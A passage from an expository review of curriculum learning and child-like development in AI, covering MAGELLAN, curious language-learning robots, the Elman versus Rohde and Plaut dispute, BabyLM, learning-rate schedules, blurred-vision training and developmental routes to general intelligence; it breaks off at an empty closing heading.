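MAGELLAN uses a separately trained copy of the language model to estimate the agent's chance of achieving a goal. This copy learns from the results of recent episodes, and because it comes to represent similar goals in similar ways, one result changes its estimates for many goals. MAGELLAN also keeps older versions of the copy and measures progress as the absolute difference between the current estimate and an older one, so a goal that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. The agent picks a share of its goals at random, falling from 100 to 20 percent, and picks the rest in proportion to measured progress.

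Gaven and colleagues trained agents on 25,000 goals for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs for each method. MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups of goals to reach a success rate of at least 90 percent on all four kinds of possible goal; the others chose goals at random or tracked progress separately for each goal. An agent with hand-made groups, including one for all the impossible goals, learned faster than MAGELLAN. When it explored at random, it first picked one of five groups, so it had a one-in-five chance of trying to grow a carnivore, compared with about one in a thousand for MAGELLAN.

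The agent that chose goals at random spent about 80 percent of its episodes on impossible ones. The comparison therefore combines two possible benefits: avoiding impossible goals and practising the others in a good order. Gaven and colleagues did not include an agent that chose at random among only the possible goals, which would have helped to separate the two.

On goals it had never seen, MAGELLAN's estimates of its success rate were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the method with hand-made groups and 0.53 for separate tracking. It was least accurate on goals about carnivores, the hardest kind, where its average error was 0.30 and it tended to overestimate its ability. A system that estimates its ability least accurately at the edge of what it can do would also have difficulty determining whether a change to itself was an improvement. MAGELLAN is not an example of deep self-modification,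 however, because its designers fixed the rule it uses to choose what to practise.

### Learning actions and sentences

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) tested whether curiosity could help robots understand sentences they had not practised. The simulated robots looked like small truck cranes, each with two wheels, a jointed arm, a low-resolution camera and touch sensors. They received commands such as "push left blue cone", which combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five objects. The robots trained on 60 of the 180 possible sentences. A robot earned a reward for carrying out its command, and whenever it achieved any of the goals, even the wrong one, a simulated tutor described what it had done.

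The curious robots also earned a reward for information gain, a measure of how much an observation changed the robot's internal estimate of its situation. Information gain differs from learning progress because a robot that turns round and sees which object is behind it gains information, but may be no better at predicting what happens next time.

After 60,000 rounds of training, the fully curious robots carried out 85.1 percent of the commands they had not trained on, while robots without curiosity carried out 41 percent. When Tinker and colleagues trained the robots without curiosity for 120,000 rounds, their success rate rose to 80.8 percent. Curiosity roughly halved the training needed, but robots could learn nearly as well without it if they trained for longer.

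The robots' learning resembled children's in some ways. They could follow the sentences they had practised long before they could follow new combinations of the same words. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that the robot had to go near the green pole when told to watch the magenta pillar, and vice versa. In nine of ten robots, performance on these exceptions rose, fell and rose again, much as children often say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. None of the ten robots trained without the exceptions showed this pattern. But the robots trained with the exceptions often failed to master them. Their final success rates ranged from 5 to 90 percent, with an average of 51.

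With a smaller vocabulary of four verbs, four colours and three objects, success on new sentences fell to 29 percent. Tinker and colleagues conclude that a larger set of combinations greatly helps a learner to generalise. However, the robots with the small vocabulary also had fewer examples, since they trained on only 16 sentences, a third of the 48 possible. Each verb appeared in about four training sentences, compared with ten in the larger set. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from vocabulary size and how much from the number of examples.

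All the robots received the full range of commands from the start. Tinker and colleagues suggest that teaching simple tasks before complex combinations might speed up learning, but they did not test this.

### Fast learning and useful learning

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train a model on reasoning problems, some of which the model may have written itself. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from the differences in their results. If it makes eight attempts at a problem that it solves half the time, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 99 percent. If it solves the problem only 1 percent of the time, the chance is about 8 percent, and most of the computation is wasted. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) discusses methods that predict which problems will improve the model most, and proposes using the results on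 one problem to update the predictions for similar ones. *Actor-Curator* (2026) describes a method that also chooses problems during training and aims to improve the model's performance on the whole collection.

The problem on which a model improves fastest may not be the most useful one for it to learn. Choosing problems by learning progress helps a learner avoid noise, but not trivia. For example, it could make steady progress for years by memorising telephone numbers. Schmidhuber assumes that explaining the past better can only help with later tasks, and acknowledges that this ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm.

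*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives three conditions under which practising the fastest-improving task is the best choice. All tasks must matter equally, practice on one must not immediately affect performance on the others, and it must not change how much the learner can gain from later practice. Developmental bootstrapping violates the last condition, because the point of learning an early skill is to make later practice more productive. A learner that considers only its current progress will therefore undervalue skills that prepare it to learn others.

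Past progress can also be a poor guide to future progress. The learner may have changed since it last tried a task, and if it has never succeeded at a task, it has no progress to measure. At one point, Gaven and colleagues' agent had mastered grasping and growing plants but was making no progress on anything else, so its progress estimates didn't favor any goal over another. When the researchers then replaced all the goals, the method with hand-made groups sooner found new goals to learn.

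Pappalardo and colleagues try to correct both faults with a language model's general knowledge. Before training starts, the language model judges which tasks are likely to help with which others. Leaving out some rescaling, each task then receives the priority

progress × (importance + α × downstream potential)

where downstream potential is an estimate of how much the task would help with tasks the learner has not yet solved, and α sets how much this counts. Suppose a learner's progress is 0.10 at jumping, which helps with nothing else, and 0.06 at gathering wood, which it needs for making tools. If both tasks have an importance of 1, α is 1, and gathering wood has a downstream potential of 2, then jumping scores 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and gathering wood scores 0.06 × 3 = 0.18. The learner should gather wood. For tasks at which the learner has had little or no success, the language model also judges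 which skills it would need before direct practice could help.

The researchers tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. When the aim was to learn one particular goal, the method made substantial progress on some goals where learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. When the aim was to do well on all 256, the gains were modest for a learner that could use only the game's basic actions, and larger for one that could also build new behaviours from those it had already learned.

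## Does starting small or easy help a neural network?

Researchers can test the effect of order most directly in neural networks, because they can train identical networks on the same data in different orders. The dispute began with language, when Elman (1993) reported in *Learning and development in neural networks* that a network could learn a small grammar only if its data or its memory started small. He suggested that the limits of childhood might be necessary for learning some complex subjects.

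### Elman's network

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist, wrote an artificial grammar with ten nouns, twelve verbs and the word "who". It produced sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network read one word at a time and was trained to predict the next. To predict "see" rather than "sees", it had to remember "boys" while reading the clause in between. Its memory was a copy of its own internal activity from the previous step, which it received along with each new word.

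When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed even on sentences it had been trained on. It sometimes made a verb agree with a distant noun but got a closer pair wrong, as in "girl chase".

Elman then tried two ways of starting small:

| Phase | Staged data: sentences with "who" clauses | Staged memory: span in words |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 3–4 |
| 2 | 25% | 4–5 |
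| 3 | 50% | 5–6 |
| 4 | 75% | 6–7 |
| 5 | 100% | No limit |

Elman tried staging the data, which is a curriculum, and staging the network's memory, which is a maturational constraint. To stage the memory, he gave the network the full language throughout but erased its memory every few words. The network learned the grammar both ways and could handle new sentences. With staged memory, the first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five, because much of what the network read was still too long for it to use.

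Elman thought the full language allowed too many partly correct solutions. A network of this kind changes its connections in small steps and keeps no record of past examples, so it can't easily abandon a poor solution. Training on short sentences first helped it learn to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, and these distinctions then helped it learn the longer sentences.

He also argued that such networks become less able to learn as they train. The correction that passes through a unit is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the unit's activity, between 0 and 1. This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when a is 0.99. Training pushes many units towards 0 or 1, so early examples change the network more easily than later ones.

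For the same reason, a bad start can do lasting damage. Elman's example was a task called exclusive-or, in which the network must output 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If the trainer leaves out the case where both inputs are 1, the other three cases also fit a simpler rule, "output 1 if either input is 1", and the network will usually learn that instead. When the missing case appears later, the network cannot adjust. An easy start helps only if what the network learns from the easy examples is still useful for the hard ones.

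### Rohde and Plaut's reply

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried and failed to replicate Elman's result with staged data. They used the same type of network and nearly the same grammar, but most versions of their language also had rules based on meaning. For instance, only dogs could bark, and when "walk" had an object, the subject had to be a person and the object a dog. One version, like Elman's language, had no such rules.

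For each of six versions of the language, Rohde and Plaut trained 20 networks on the full language from the start and 20 in stages, then compared the best 16 from each group. The first group made 26 passes through a set of 10,000 sentences, three-quarters of them complex. The second made five passes through each of three easier sets, then 11 through the hard one. Staging did not improve the results for any version, and overall it made them worse. The networks that started with the full language learned it well. On the version most like Elman's, their average error fell from 2.6 before training to 0.024.

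The two studies used quite different training settings:

| Setting | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each correction) | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum (share of the last correction carried over) | None | 0.9 |
| Starting strength of connections | Within ±0.001 | Within ±1 |
| Measure of error | Squared error | Divergence between probabilities |

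When Rohde and Plaut switched to settings like Elman's, their networks did badly with or without staging. The squared error was 0.088 for networks that began with the full language and 0.107 for those that started small, compared with 0.0042 under their own settings. Elman's network therefore probably failed on the full language because of how he trained it. The weak starting connections may have contributed, since they would have made the network's internal activity almost the same whatever it had just read, leaving it little memory to learn from. But Rohde and Plaut never reproduced the benefit Elman found from staging, and their results do not explain it.

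They argue that these networks start small on their own, because they learn relations between neighbouring words before relations between words further apart. In a language where meaning limits which words can go together, the words between a subject and its verb also help the network connect the two. In "the dog who barks", for example, "barks" indicates that the subject is a single dog. A network trained only on simple sentences may learn patterns that it later has to unlearn.

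Rohde and Plaut found one exception. When they made a language in which every sentence had a "who" clause with no connection to the rest of the sentence, not even agreement in number, staging reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064. The clause contained no clues to the main sentence, so the network had to carry information across what was, in effect, noise.

In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) found that networks needed neither simplified input nor limited memory to learn a language, and that both restrictions did more harm as the language became more like English. Elman's explanation therefore fails for the task he chose, though it may still hold for others.

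### Curriculum learning

In 2009 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the idea of ordered training its usual name in a paper called *Curriculum Learning*. They defined a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions:

Q<sub>λ</sub>(z) ∝ W<sub>λ</sub>(z) × P(z)

where P(z) is how often example z occurs in the full task, and W<sub>λ</sub>(z) is a weight between 0 and 1. As λ rises from 0 to 1, no weight may fall, the variety of examples must increase, and at the end every weight is 1. A language curriculum might give short sentences a weight of 1 and long ones a weight of 0 at first, then gradually raise the weight of the long ones. Elman's staged data doesn't quite qualify, because the simple sentences disappear in the last phase.

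Bengio and colleagues found that starting with easier examples helped networks classify shapes and predict words. Later results were less consistent, and some researchers recommended showing the hardest examples first.

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compared thousands of orderings of training examples. Some networks saw easy examples first, some saw hard ones first, and others saw them in random order. In all three cases, the training set grew over time in the same way. On standard test problems, random order did as well as the other two or better. Sorting by difficulty therefore added nothing in these cases, and any benefit came from starting with a small training set that grew.

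Starting with easy examples did help when training time was short or the data was noisy, while starting with hard ones did not. When training must stop early, it may be better to spend the time on examples the network can learn quickly. In noisy data, a mislabelled image, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "truck", looks like a very hard example, so sorting from easy to hard leaves such images until later in training.

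*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing a simplified model mathematically. Easy examples help most when a task has many irrelevant features, because they make it clearer which features matter. Under some conditions, easy-first and hard-first training both beat random order. In this model, hard-first training did best only when other training settings were poorly chosen. An experimenter who compares orderings without first tuning those settings may therefore be measuring how well each ordering makes up for bad ones.

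### Language models with a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. People need at most about 100 million words to reach native ability, according to work cited in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025). The first round's texts included speech to children, transcribed conversation and children's books (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). If language models benefit from learning in the order children do, the benefit should appear in this challenge.

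Many teams tried it, sorting texts by sentence length, complexity, variety of words, or source, for example by putting speech to children before encyclopedia articles. Most of these attempts failed in the first round, though a few brought modest gains. The winning entries used a better network design and outperformed some models trained on far more text. In 2024 the best predictor of a model's success was the amount of computation used to train it. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the two.

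Curricula were popular again in the third round, in 2025, but the most effective entries changed the network's design or its training task. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), however, describes a winner that learned by filling in hidden words and changed which words it hid during training. This is closer to self-directed learning than to a fixed order of lessons. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth round, which kept both word limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

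One reason for the poor results is that sorting conversations with children by the child's age does little to sort them by difficulty. *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* examined CHILDES, a large collection of such conversations, and found that the grammar differed little between age groups. Some curricula helped with reading tasks, but most of the improvement came from leaving out text that the researchers could not classify grammatically, rather than from the order of the text. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) also cites a study in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve the learning of grammar in English, French or German.

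Examples that are hard for a person may also not be the ones that are hard for a model. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning* orders examples by their measured effect on a model during training, and reports gains of more than ten percentage points over random order on some benchmarks. Fysikoudi, Loáiciga and Sayeed (2025), in *Active Curriculum Language Modeling over a Hybrid Pre-training Method*, chose examples by how poorly the model predicted them, and beat the official baseline on several tasks. But they also tuned other settings, so the order may not explain all of the improvement.

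### Order at larger scale

Developers of large language models usually train them on each text only once, so the order of the texts has more chance to matter. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Models that saw easy texts first needed 18 to 45 percent fewer steps to match the baseline in early and middle training. Using this curriculum only as a warm-up, then switching to random order, gave a lasting performance gain of up to 3.5 percent. According to the 2026 version of the paper, the best signs of a text's difficulty were how far it could be compressed, how varied its vocabulary was, and how readable it was.

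In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. They sorted texts by the typical age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs, and compared each order with random order. In models with up to 160 million parameters (adjustable connections), random order led to a kind of instability late in training that the sorted orders avoided. The difference mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters, and they saw no persistent advantage from sorting at one billion.

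They also tracked 14 measurements of the network's connections to look for stages in the training itself. The smallest models went through the same sequence of phases whatever the training order, though the time they spent in each phase varied. This fits Rohde and Plaut's view that a network progresses from simple to complex patterns largely on its own.

The order did affect particular skills. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, while sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. The reason is unclear because sorting by these scores also sorted the texts by source. The texts ranked as easy included a lot of computer code, even though few people would consider code suitable for a beginner.

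### The learning rate

The size of each correction a network makes, its learning rate, usually falls during training. This can determine which order is best. Suppose a learner has to estimate a single number, w, and adjusts its estimate after each example x:

w<sub>t</sub> = w<sub>t−1</sub> + η<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> − w<sub>t−1</sub>)

where η<sub>t</sub> is the learning rate at step t. If η<sub>t</sub> = 1/t, the final estimate is the plain average of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. If η stays at 0.01, each further step reduces the influence of an earlier example by 1 percent. The last example then counts about 150 times as much as one 500 steps earlier, because 0.99<sup>500</sup> is about 0.0066. Networks are far more complicated, but they too tend to favour recent data when the learning rate stays high.

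For data in random order, a falling learning rate works well because it averages out noise. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Straight to Zero* that lowering the rate steadily to zero beat other schedules and, in one comparison, could have saved 60 percent of the computation.

A falling rate is less suitable when the best data comes last. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted 30 billion tokens from lowest to highest quality. With a constant learning rate, this order clearly beat random order. With a standard schedule, the rate at the end was only one three-hundredth of its peak, so the model could hardly learn from the best texts. Luo and colleagues tried keeping the rate constant and averaging the last few saved versions of the model, which reduces noise in another way:

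| Order of texts | Learning rate | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---:|
| Random | Falls near the end | 50.56 |
| Worst to best | Falls near the end | 50.34 |
| Random | Constant, with averaging | 49.94 |
| Worst to best | Constant, with averaging | 50.95 |

The sorted order was slightly worse than random order under one schedule and a full point better under the other. Its gain over the best standard method was only 0.39 points, but this rose to 1.2 points when good texts were scarce and most of them came late, as they do in the training of many current models.

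*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal in more than 250 training runs. In the main experiments, models trained first on general web text, then on more web text and a fixed amount of mathematical text, which the researchers introduced early or late in this second period. If the learning rate fell throughout the second period, models learned the mathematical text better when it came earlier, mixed with web text. If the rate stayed constant, it was best to save all the mathematical text for the end. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematical text was introduced and lowering it only towards the end.

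A developer's report, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), provides similar evidence. Adding more curated data in the last tenth of training gave the best result when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling all along. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) shows that the best point to add good data can come well before the end of training, and that developers can predict where it will be.

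These findings explain some earlier failures of ordered training, since researchers often tested new orders with learning rates suited to random order. But they are weak evidence for developmental bootstrapping. The texts differed in quality or subject more than in difficulty, and the late ones had more influence partly because the model had less time to forget them. The same results could occur even if the early texts did not make the later ones easier to learn.

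### Blurred images first

Vision offers a closer comparison with infants, whose sight starts out blurred. For *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (2018), Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues trained networks to recognise faces. Networks that saw blurred images before sharp ones could later recognise faces across a wide range of blur, while those trained only on sharp images coped badly with it. The first layer of the networks that started with blurred images also responded to larger areas of the image, which suggests that they had learned to use the overall arrangement of a face.

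In 2021 Hojin Jang and Frank Tong confirmed the result for faces, but found that networks trained to recognise objects lost their tolerance of blur once they moved on to sharp images. In 2023 Sou Yoshihara and colleagues made networks more tolerant of blur by mixing blurred and sharp images throughout training. A learner may need certain examples without needing to see them first, as in the proof by Wang and colleagues about chains of steps.

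In a 2025 study, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Zejin Lu, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues imitated more of an infant's sight. They used decades of measurements to work out how sharpness, sensitivity to contrast and colour vision improve from birth to adulthood, then changed the training images to match.

One test measured shape bias. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people nearly always call it a cat, but many networks go by the texture and call it an elephant. In an earlier experiment, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time, and a standard network about 22 percent. The networks trained on the developmental diet relied on shape more than any others the researchers knew of. They were also better at recognising distorted images and harder to fool with small changes designed to mislead them. They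 outperformed much larger models trained on far more images.

This is the best evidence so far that imitating an infant's limits can improve a machine. Lu and colleagues found that the gradual improvement in contrast sensitivity mattered most, although earlier work had focused on blur. However, the networks on the diet both saw degraded images and saw them in a particular order, so comparing them with ordinarily trained networks doesn't separate the two effects.

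### Critical periods

Early blur can also do permanent harm. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto tested this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), with childhood cataracts in mind. They trained networks to classify small photographs, using blurred ones at first and then sharp ones for long enough to fully train a new network. If the blur lasted more than about 40 passes through the data, the networks never caught up with those that had seen sharp images from the start. In the worst cases, they made about three times as many errors.

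Other early problems did little lasting harm. Networks that began with upside-down photographs recovered, probably because such pictures still contain the same edges and textures. But blur had removed detail that the networks would later need. The researchers also found that how strongly a network's answers depended on its connections rose quickly at the start of training and then fell. Networks were most vulnerable around the peak. Critical periods appeared even with a constant learning rate, so shrinking corrections cannot be the whole explanation.

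Achille and colleagues' and Vogelsang and colleagues' results are compatible because the two groups tested different things. Achille and colleagues shrank each photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, leaving one-sixteenth as many independent points, then measured accuracy on sharp images. Vogelsang and colleagues tested tolerance of blur, and the faces in their blurred images remained recognisable. Blurred training may therefore teach a network to use large patterns but make it somewhat worse at fine detail. The outcome depends on when the blurring ends, just as the iCub robot's results depended on when its neck was unlocked.

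### When order matters

The order of training examples tends to make little lasting difference when a network has plenty of varied data, enough capacity and training time, and settings that suit the task. Such a network learns simple patterns first whatever the order, and later examples correct most of the effects of earlier ones. This is why Rohde and Plaut's networks did not need to start with simple sentences and why the advantages that Elgaar and Amiri found shrank in larger models.

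The order of training examples matters more when training stops early, when the data contains many errors, or when the learning rate gives some examples much more influence than others. In these cases, a good order usually saves time or improves the result a little, but other changes to training can often do the same.

In a few cases, a bad start may do lasting harm. A network that learns the wrong rule for exclusive-or, or that sees only blurred photographs for too long, may stay worse however much good data follows. The evidence for such harm is stronger than the evidence that a network needs an easy start. In a machine's early education, including everything essential may matter more than starting with the easiest material.

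## Is childlike development a route to general intelligence?

The experiments described so far each deal with one part of development, such as reaching, counting or learning grammar. Some researchers have planned complete programmes, in which a machine would start with roughly an infant's abilities and keep learning until it could do most of what an adult can. This goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) takes its version of the goal from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wanted a system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. The computer scientist Yann LeCun dislikes the term AGI because human intelligence is quite specialised, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

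### Cog and the AGI Preschool

In 1993 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to build Cog, a robot shaped like a person from the waist up. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (1998), Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues explain that they wanted Cog to develop much as a human infant does, building each new skill on earlier ones. For example, Cog first learned to move its eyes to a target, then applied what it had learned to pointing its arm at one.

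The group also thought that a childlike robot had to learn from people. "A child doesn't learn by sitting in a black box," Brian Scassellati, a member of the group, told MIT News. They built a separate robot head with facial expressions, so that a person teaching it could see how well it was doing and make the lesson simpler or harder. Their work on social skills got as far as a robot that could find a face, locate its eyes and copy a nod or a shake of the head. The project had ended by 2003.

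Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that Cog's builders should have made it as a simulation. Bugaj and Goertzel, who also have a theory of the stages an artificial mind might go through, proposed a school for both teaching and testing AI that could exist entirely in a virtual world (*AGI Preschool*, 2009). Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, suggest equipping such a school with a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, objects to handle, balls to kick or throw, and a place to act out roles. They wanted the AI to show abilities similar to a child's, not to imitate a child exactly. Researchers could measure these abilities with tests that psychologists already give to young children.

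Goertzel (2008), in *AGI Intelligence Testing*, based the preschool's own tests on the idea that there are several kinds of intelligence. The tasks included analysing how a machine works and creating a mime to explain something. A review of the proposal, *Paper Summary*, objects that such tasks assume the ability to communicate, when learning to communicate is the main problem and comes before preschool. *SEDRo* (2020) similarly points out that most tests of human-level intelligence require language. It suggests borrowing experiments from infant psychology, in which babies' behaviour shows whether something is familiar or new to them.

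### From perception to reading

Stefik and Price plan a longer education that would start before language and continue past it. Their three kinds of competence build on one another. Innate competences let a machine begin to learn, self-developed ones let it learn from its own mistakes, and socially developed ones mean it doesn't have to discover everything for itself. In people, the first two kinds grow more slowly after childhood, but social learning speeds up once a child can talk and read, and continues throughout life.

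Stefik and Price divide the path into six groups of competences and mark two gaps that developmental robots had not crossed:

| Competences | What the child gains | Gap that begins here |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and handling objects | Mental models of the physical world and its own body | |
| Goals and multi-step actions | Ways to combine actions into larger units | |
| Curiosity | Control over its attention and its own goals | Speaking Gap |
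| Imitation | Ability to learn from what others do and are trying to do | |
| Imagination, coordination and play | Judgment about which people and information to trust | |
| Language and communication | Ability to read, and then to learn by reading | Reading Gap |

Stefik and Price give an example of how much a child knows before it can say much. A toddler sees his father standing at a closed cupboard with his arms full of parcels, and opens the door for him. To do this, the toddler has to recognise that his father wants to put the parcels inside, needs both hands to hold them, and will drop some if he tries the door himself. They think that a machine needs this kind of understanding before it can learn to talk as people do.

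Robots had reached the edge of the Speaking Gap, which corresponds to a child of about three. The ITALK project used the iCub robot to study development up to about age two. The robot learned the names of objects, then words for actions and qualities, then some simple grammar. An earlier program, CELL, learned the names of seven kinds of toys from recordings of mothers talking to their infants, but it had no goals and no conversation partner.

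Stefik and Price suspect that robots stopped there because they had little reason to talk. Children talk to agree on whose turn it is, settle the rules of a game or show a friend how something works, but researchers had let robots play only by themselves. They suggest building play spaces, like those in children's museums, where robots could play with people and one another.

In their account, reading also depends on earlier social experience. A child who hears the story of the three bears knows that real bears don't live in cottages. From stories, and from playmates who tease or make things up, children learn that people say things for their own purposes and that some sources deserve more trust than others. Stefik and Price think language models lack this background, and that a machine with it could read critically, checking what it reads against its own experience.

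However, no machine has gone through the whole sequence. The ITALK demonstration combined several systems that had been developed separately. Angelo Cangelosi and Matthew Schlesinger write, in a textbook quoted by Stefik and Price, that most studies in the field investigate only one mechanism and assume the earlier abilities. The claim that each group of competences prepares the next therefore rests mainly on what happens in children. Even in children, one skill doesn't always prepare the next, as new walkers on steep slopes show.

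If the plan worked, engineers could copy the results into other machines, but Stefik and Price advise against using just one original. Machines copied from the same original would share its weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one would work on all of them.

### Learning by observation and by action

To train a model, engineers now collect and clean the data, choose a training method and decide when to change to another. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik want the machine to do this work itself, and they propose a design in which three connected systems would do it.

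System A learns by observation. It discovers regularities by predicting what it will sense, much as infants pick up the sounds of the language around them. Networks that learn from large collections of text or images work in a similar way. System A can learn from enormous amounts of data, but it cannot determine what data it needs, and it has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences.

System B learns by action, trying things and adjusting its behaviour based on the results, as infants do when they learn to walk. It can find solutions that nobody has shown it. But it needs a great many attempts and a clear measure of success, and it struggles when there are many possible actions.

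Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a simpler description of the world and predict the results of an action before System B takes it. System A's prediction errors can also serve as a reward for curiosity. System B can collect more useful observations for System A by turning the head or picking up an object.

System M switches between these ways of learning. It monitors a few signals, such as prediction errors, uncertainty and tiredness, and connects or disconnects the other parts accordingly, but does not process images or control muscles itself. When a child gets a new toy, for instance, System M might first have the child watch someone else use it, then activate System B so the child tries the same thing. During sleep it would shut off the senses and the muscles and replay memories for the other two systems to learn from. Researchers have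 built parts of such a controller, but Dupoux and colleagues offer the complete design only as a blueprint.

System M stays the same throughout the machine's life, whereas people can learn new ways of learning at school. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a fixed System M could still support learning from a teacher, because it could treat signals such as pointing or a direct gaze as cues to pay attention. A machine might even learn from its teacher to test itself after each lesson. That would be a modest kind of deep self-modification, but the machine could not change the built-in rules that determine when it explores, plans or acts.

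### How to start all three systems

Dupoux and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which none of the three systems can easily begin without the others. System A needs the data that well-chosen actions produce. System B needs System A's description of the world to choose its actions well. System M needs reliable signals of error and uncertainty from Systems A and B, which in turn need System M to direct their learning.

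Their solution has two levels. The inner level is a lifetime of learning, and the outer level imitates evolution. A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of the genes and determines how all three systems start out:

A<sub>0</sub>, B<sub>0</sub>, M = Init(φ)

During its life, the machine then updates Systems A and B through experience in its environment, Env:

A<sub>i+1</sub>, B<sub>i+1</sub> = Update(M, A<sub>i</sub>, B<sub>i</sub>, Env)

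M has no subscript because it doesn't change. At the end of the machine's life, a scoring rule assigns a score to its performance throughout. The outer loop uses the scores from many lives to find a better φ, which the next generation starts with. People design only the scoring rule and the environments.

The outer loop does the job that Turing gave to the experimenter. It also takes over any deep changes to System M. No individual machine has to judge whether a new way of learning would be an improvement, because the outer loop scores each machine's results after that machine's life is over.

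This solution could require a huge amount of computation, because a whole lifetime counts as a single trial. Dupoux and colleagues expect the outer loop to need millions of lifetimes, each with millions of pieces of data. If a useful childhood lasts five years and a simulator runs a hundred times faster than real life, one childhood takes about 18 days. Engineers could run many childhoods side by side, but each generation can't start until the one before has been scored, so a thousand generations would take 50 years.

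Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may only move the problem from the individual to its ancestors. They speculate that evolution began with simple animals in surroundings where a little flexibility was enough. Machines could begin the same way, in simulated worlds that become more varied and less predictable with each generation, so that the whole population would follow a curriculum as well as each learner.

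The outer loop might not produce a humanlike childhood. When an evolutionary search set the rewards for simple agents in grid worlds, none of the schedules it found followed the order of human development. If designers want the machine to develop like a child, they may have to build that into the environments or the scoring rule, and they would then need evidence that it helps.

In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues thought that machines able to learn a broad range of things entirely by themselves were probably decades away. Their estimate is only about autonomous learning, so a machine could match people at most jobs well before then if engineers continued to manage its training.

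### The argument from language models

The success of language models is the strongest evidence that a machine doesn't need to develop like a child. They began with text, without a body, playmates or caregivers. By late 2026 they could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Systems built to develop like children have done nothing comparable. Stefik and Price write that the abilities of developmental AIs did not surpass those of a child too young to walk well.

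Language models also learned in an order that Stefik and Price's path does not allow. They started with reading, which comes last on that path, after years of handling objects, imitating others and talking. Stefik and Price hypothesize that an AI needs the same core competences as a person to acquire language. If acquiring language means being able to hold a conversation, follow instructions and write a clear explanation, language models are a counterexample.

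Some earlier researchers had left room for this possibility. Adams and colleagues decided not to put competences in a fixed order, because different approaches to AGI pursued them in very different orders. Developmental roboticists usually wanted to start with perception and movement, while researchers who worked with logic found it more natural to start with language and reasoning. Adams and colleagues also proposed a test in which an AI without a body would work through a primary school's reading lessons. In 2008 Goertzel mentioned systems taught purely through text, but only as a case that might need different tests.

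One possible reply is that language models already learn indirectly from human development. People wrote most of the text the models learn from, after years of handling objects and dealing with one another. In Stefik and Price's terms, the text contains socially developed competences that rest on all the earlier ones. This is probably a large part of why language models contain so much information about the physical world without having acted in it. But it also means a machine can benefit from development without going through it. Childlike development would then matter mainly for what people have not written down, such as how hard to grip an egg.

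Developmentalists can also argue that language models lack abilities that any general intelligence should have. The main candidates are learning after deployment, physical skill and learning from little data. LeCun, for example, now the executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), has called for systems that learn how the world works from sensory input, have a lasting memory and can plan. Whether language models lack each of these abilities is a separate question from whether a childhood would provide it.

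### Learning after deployment

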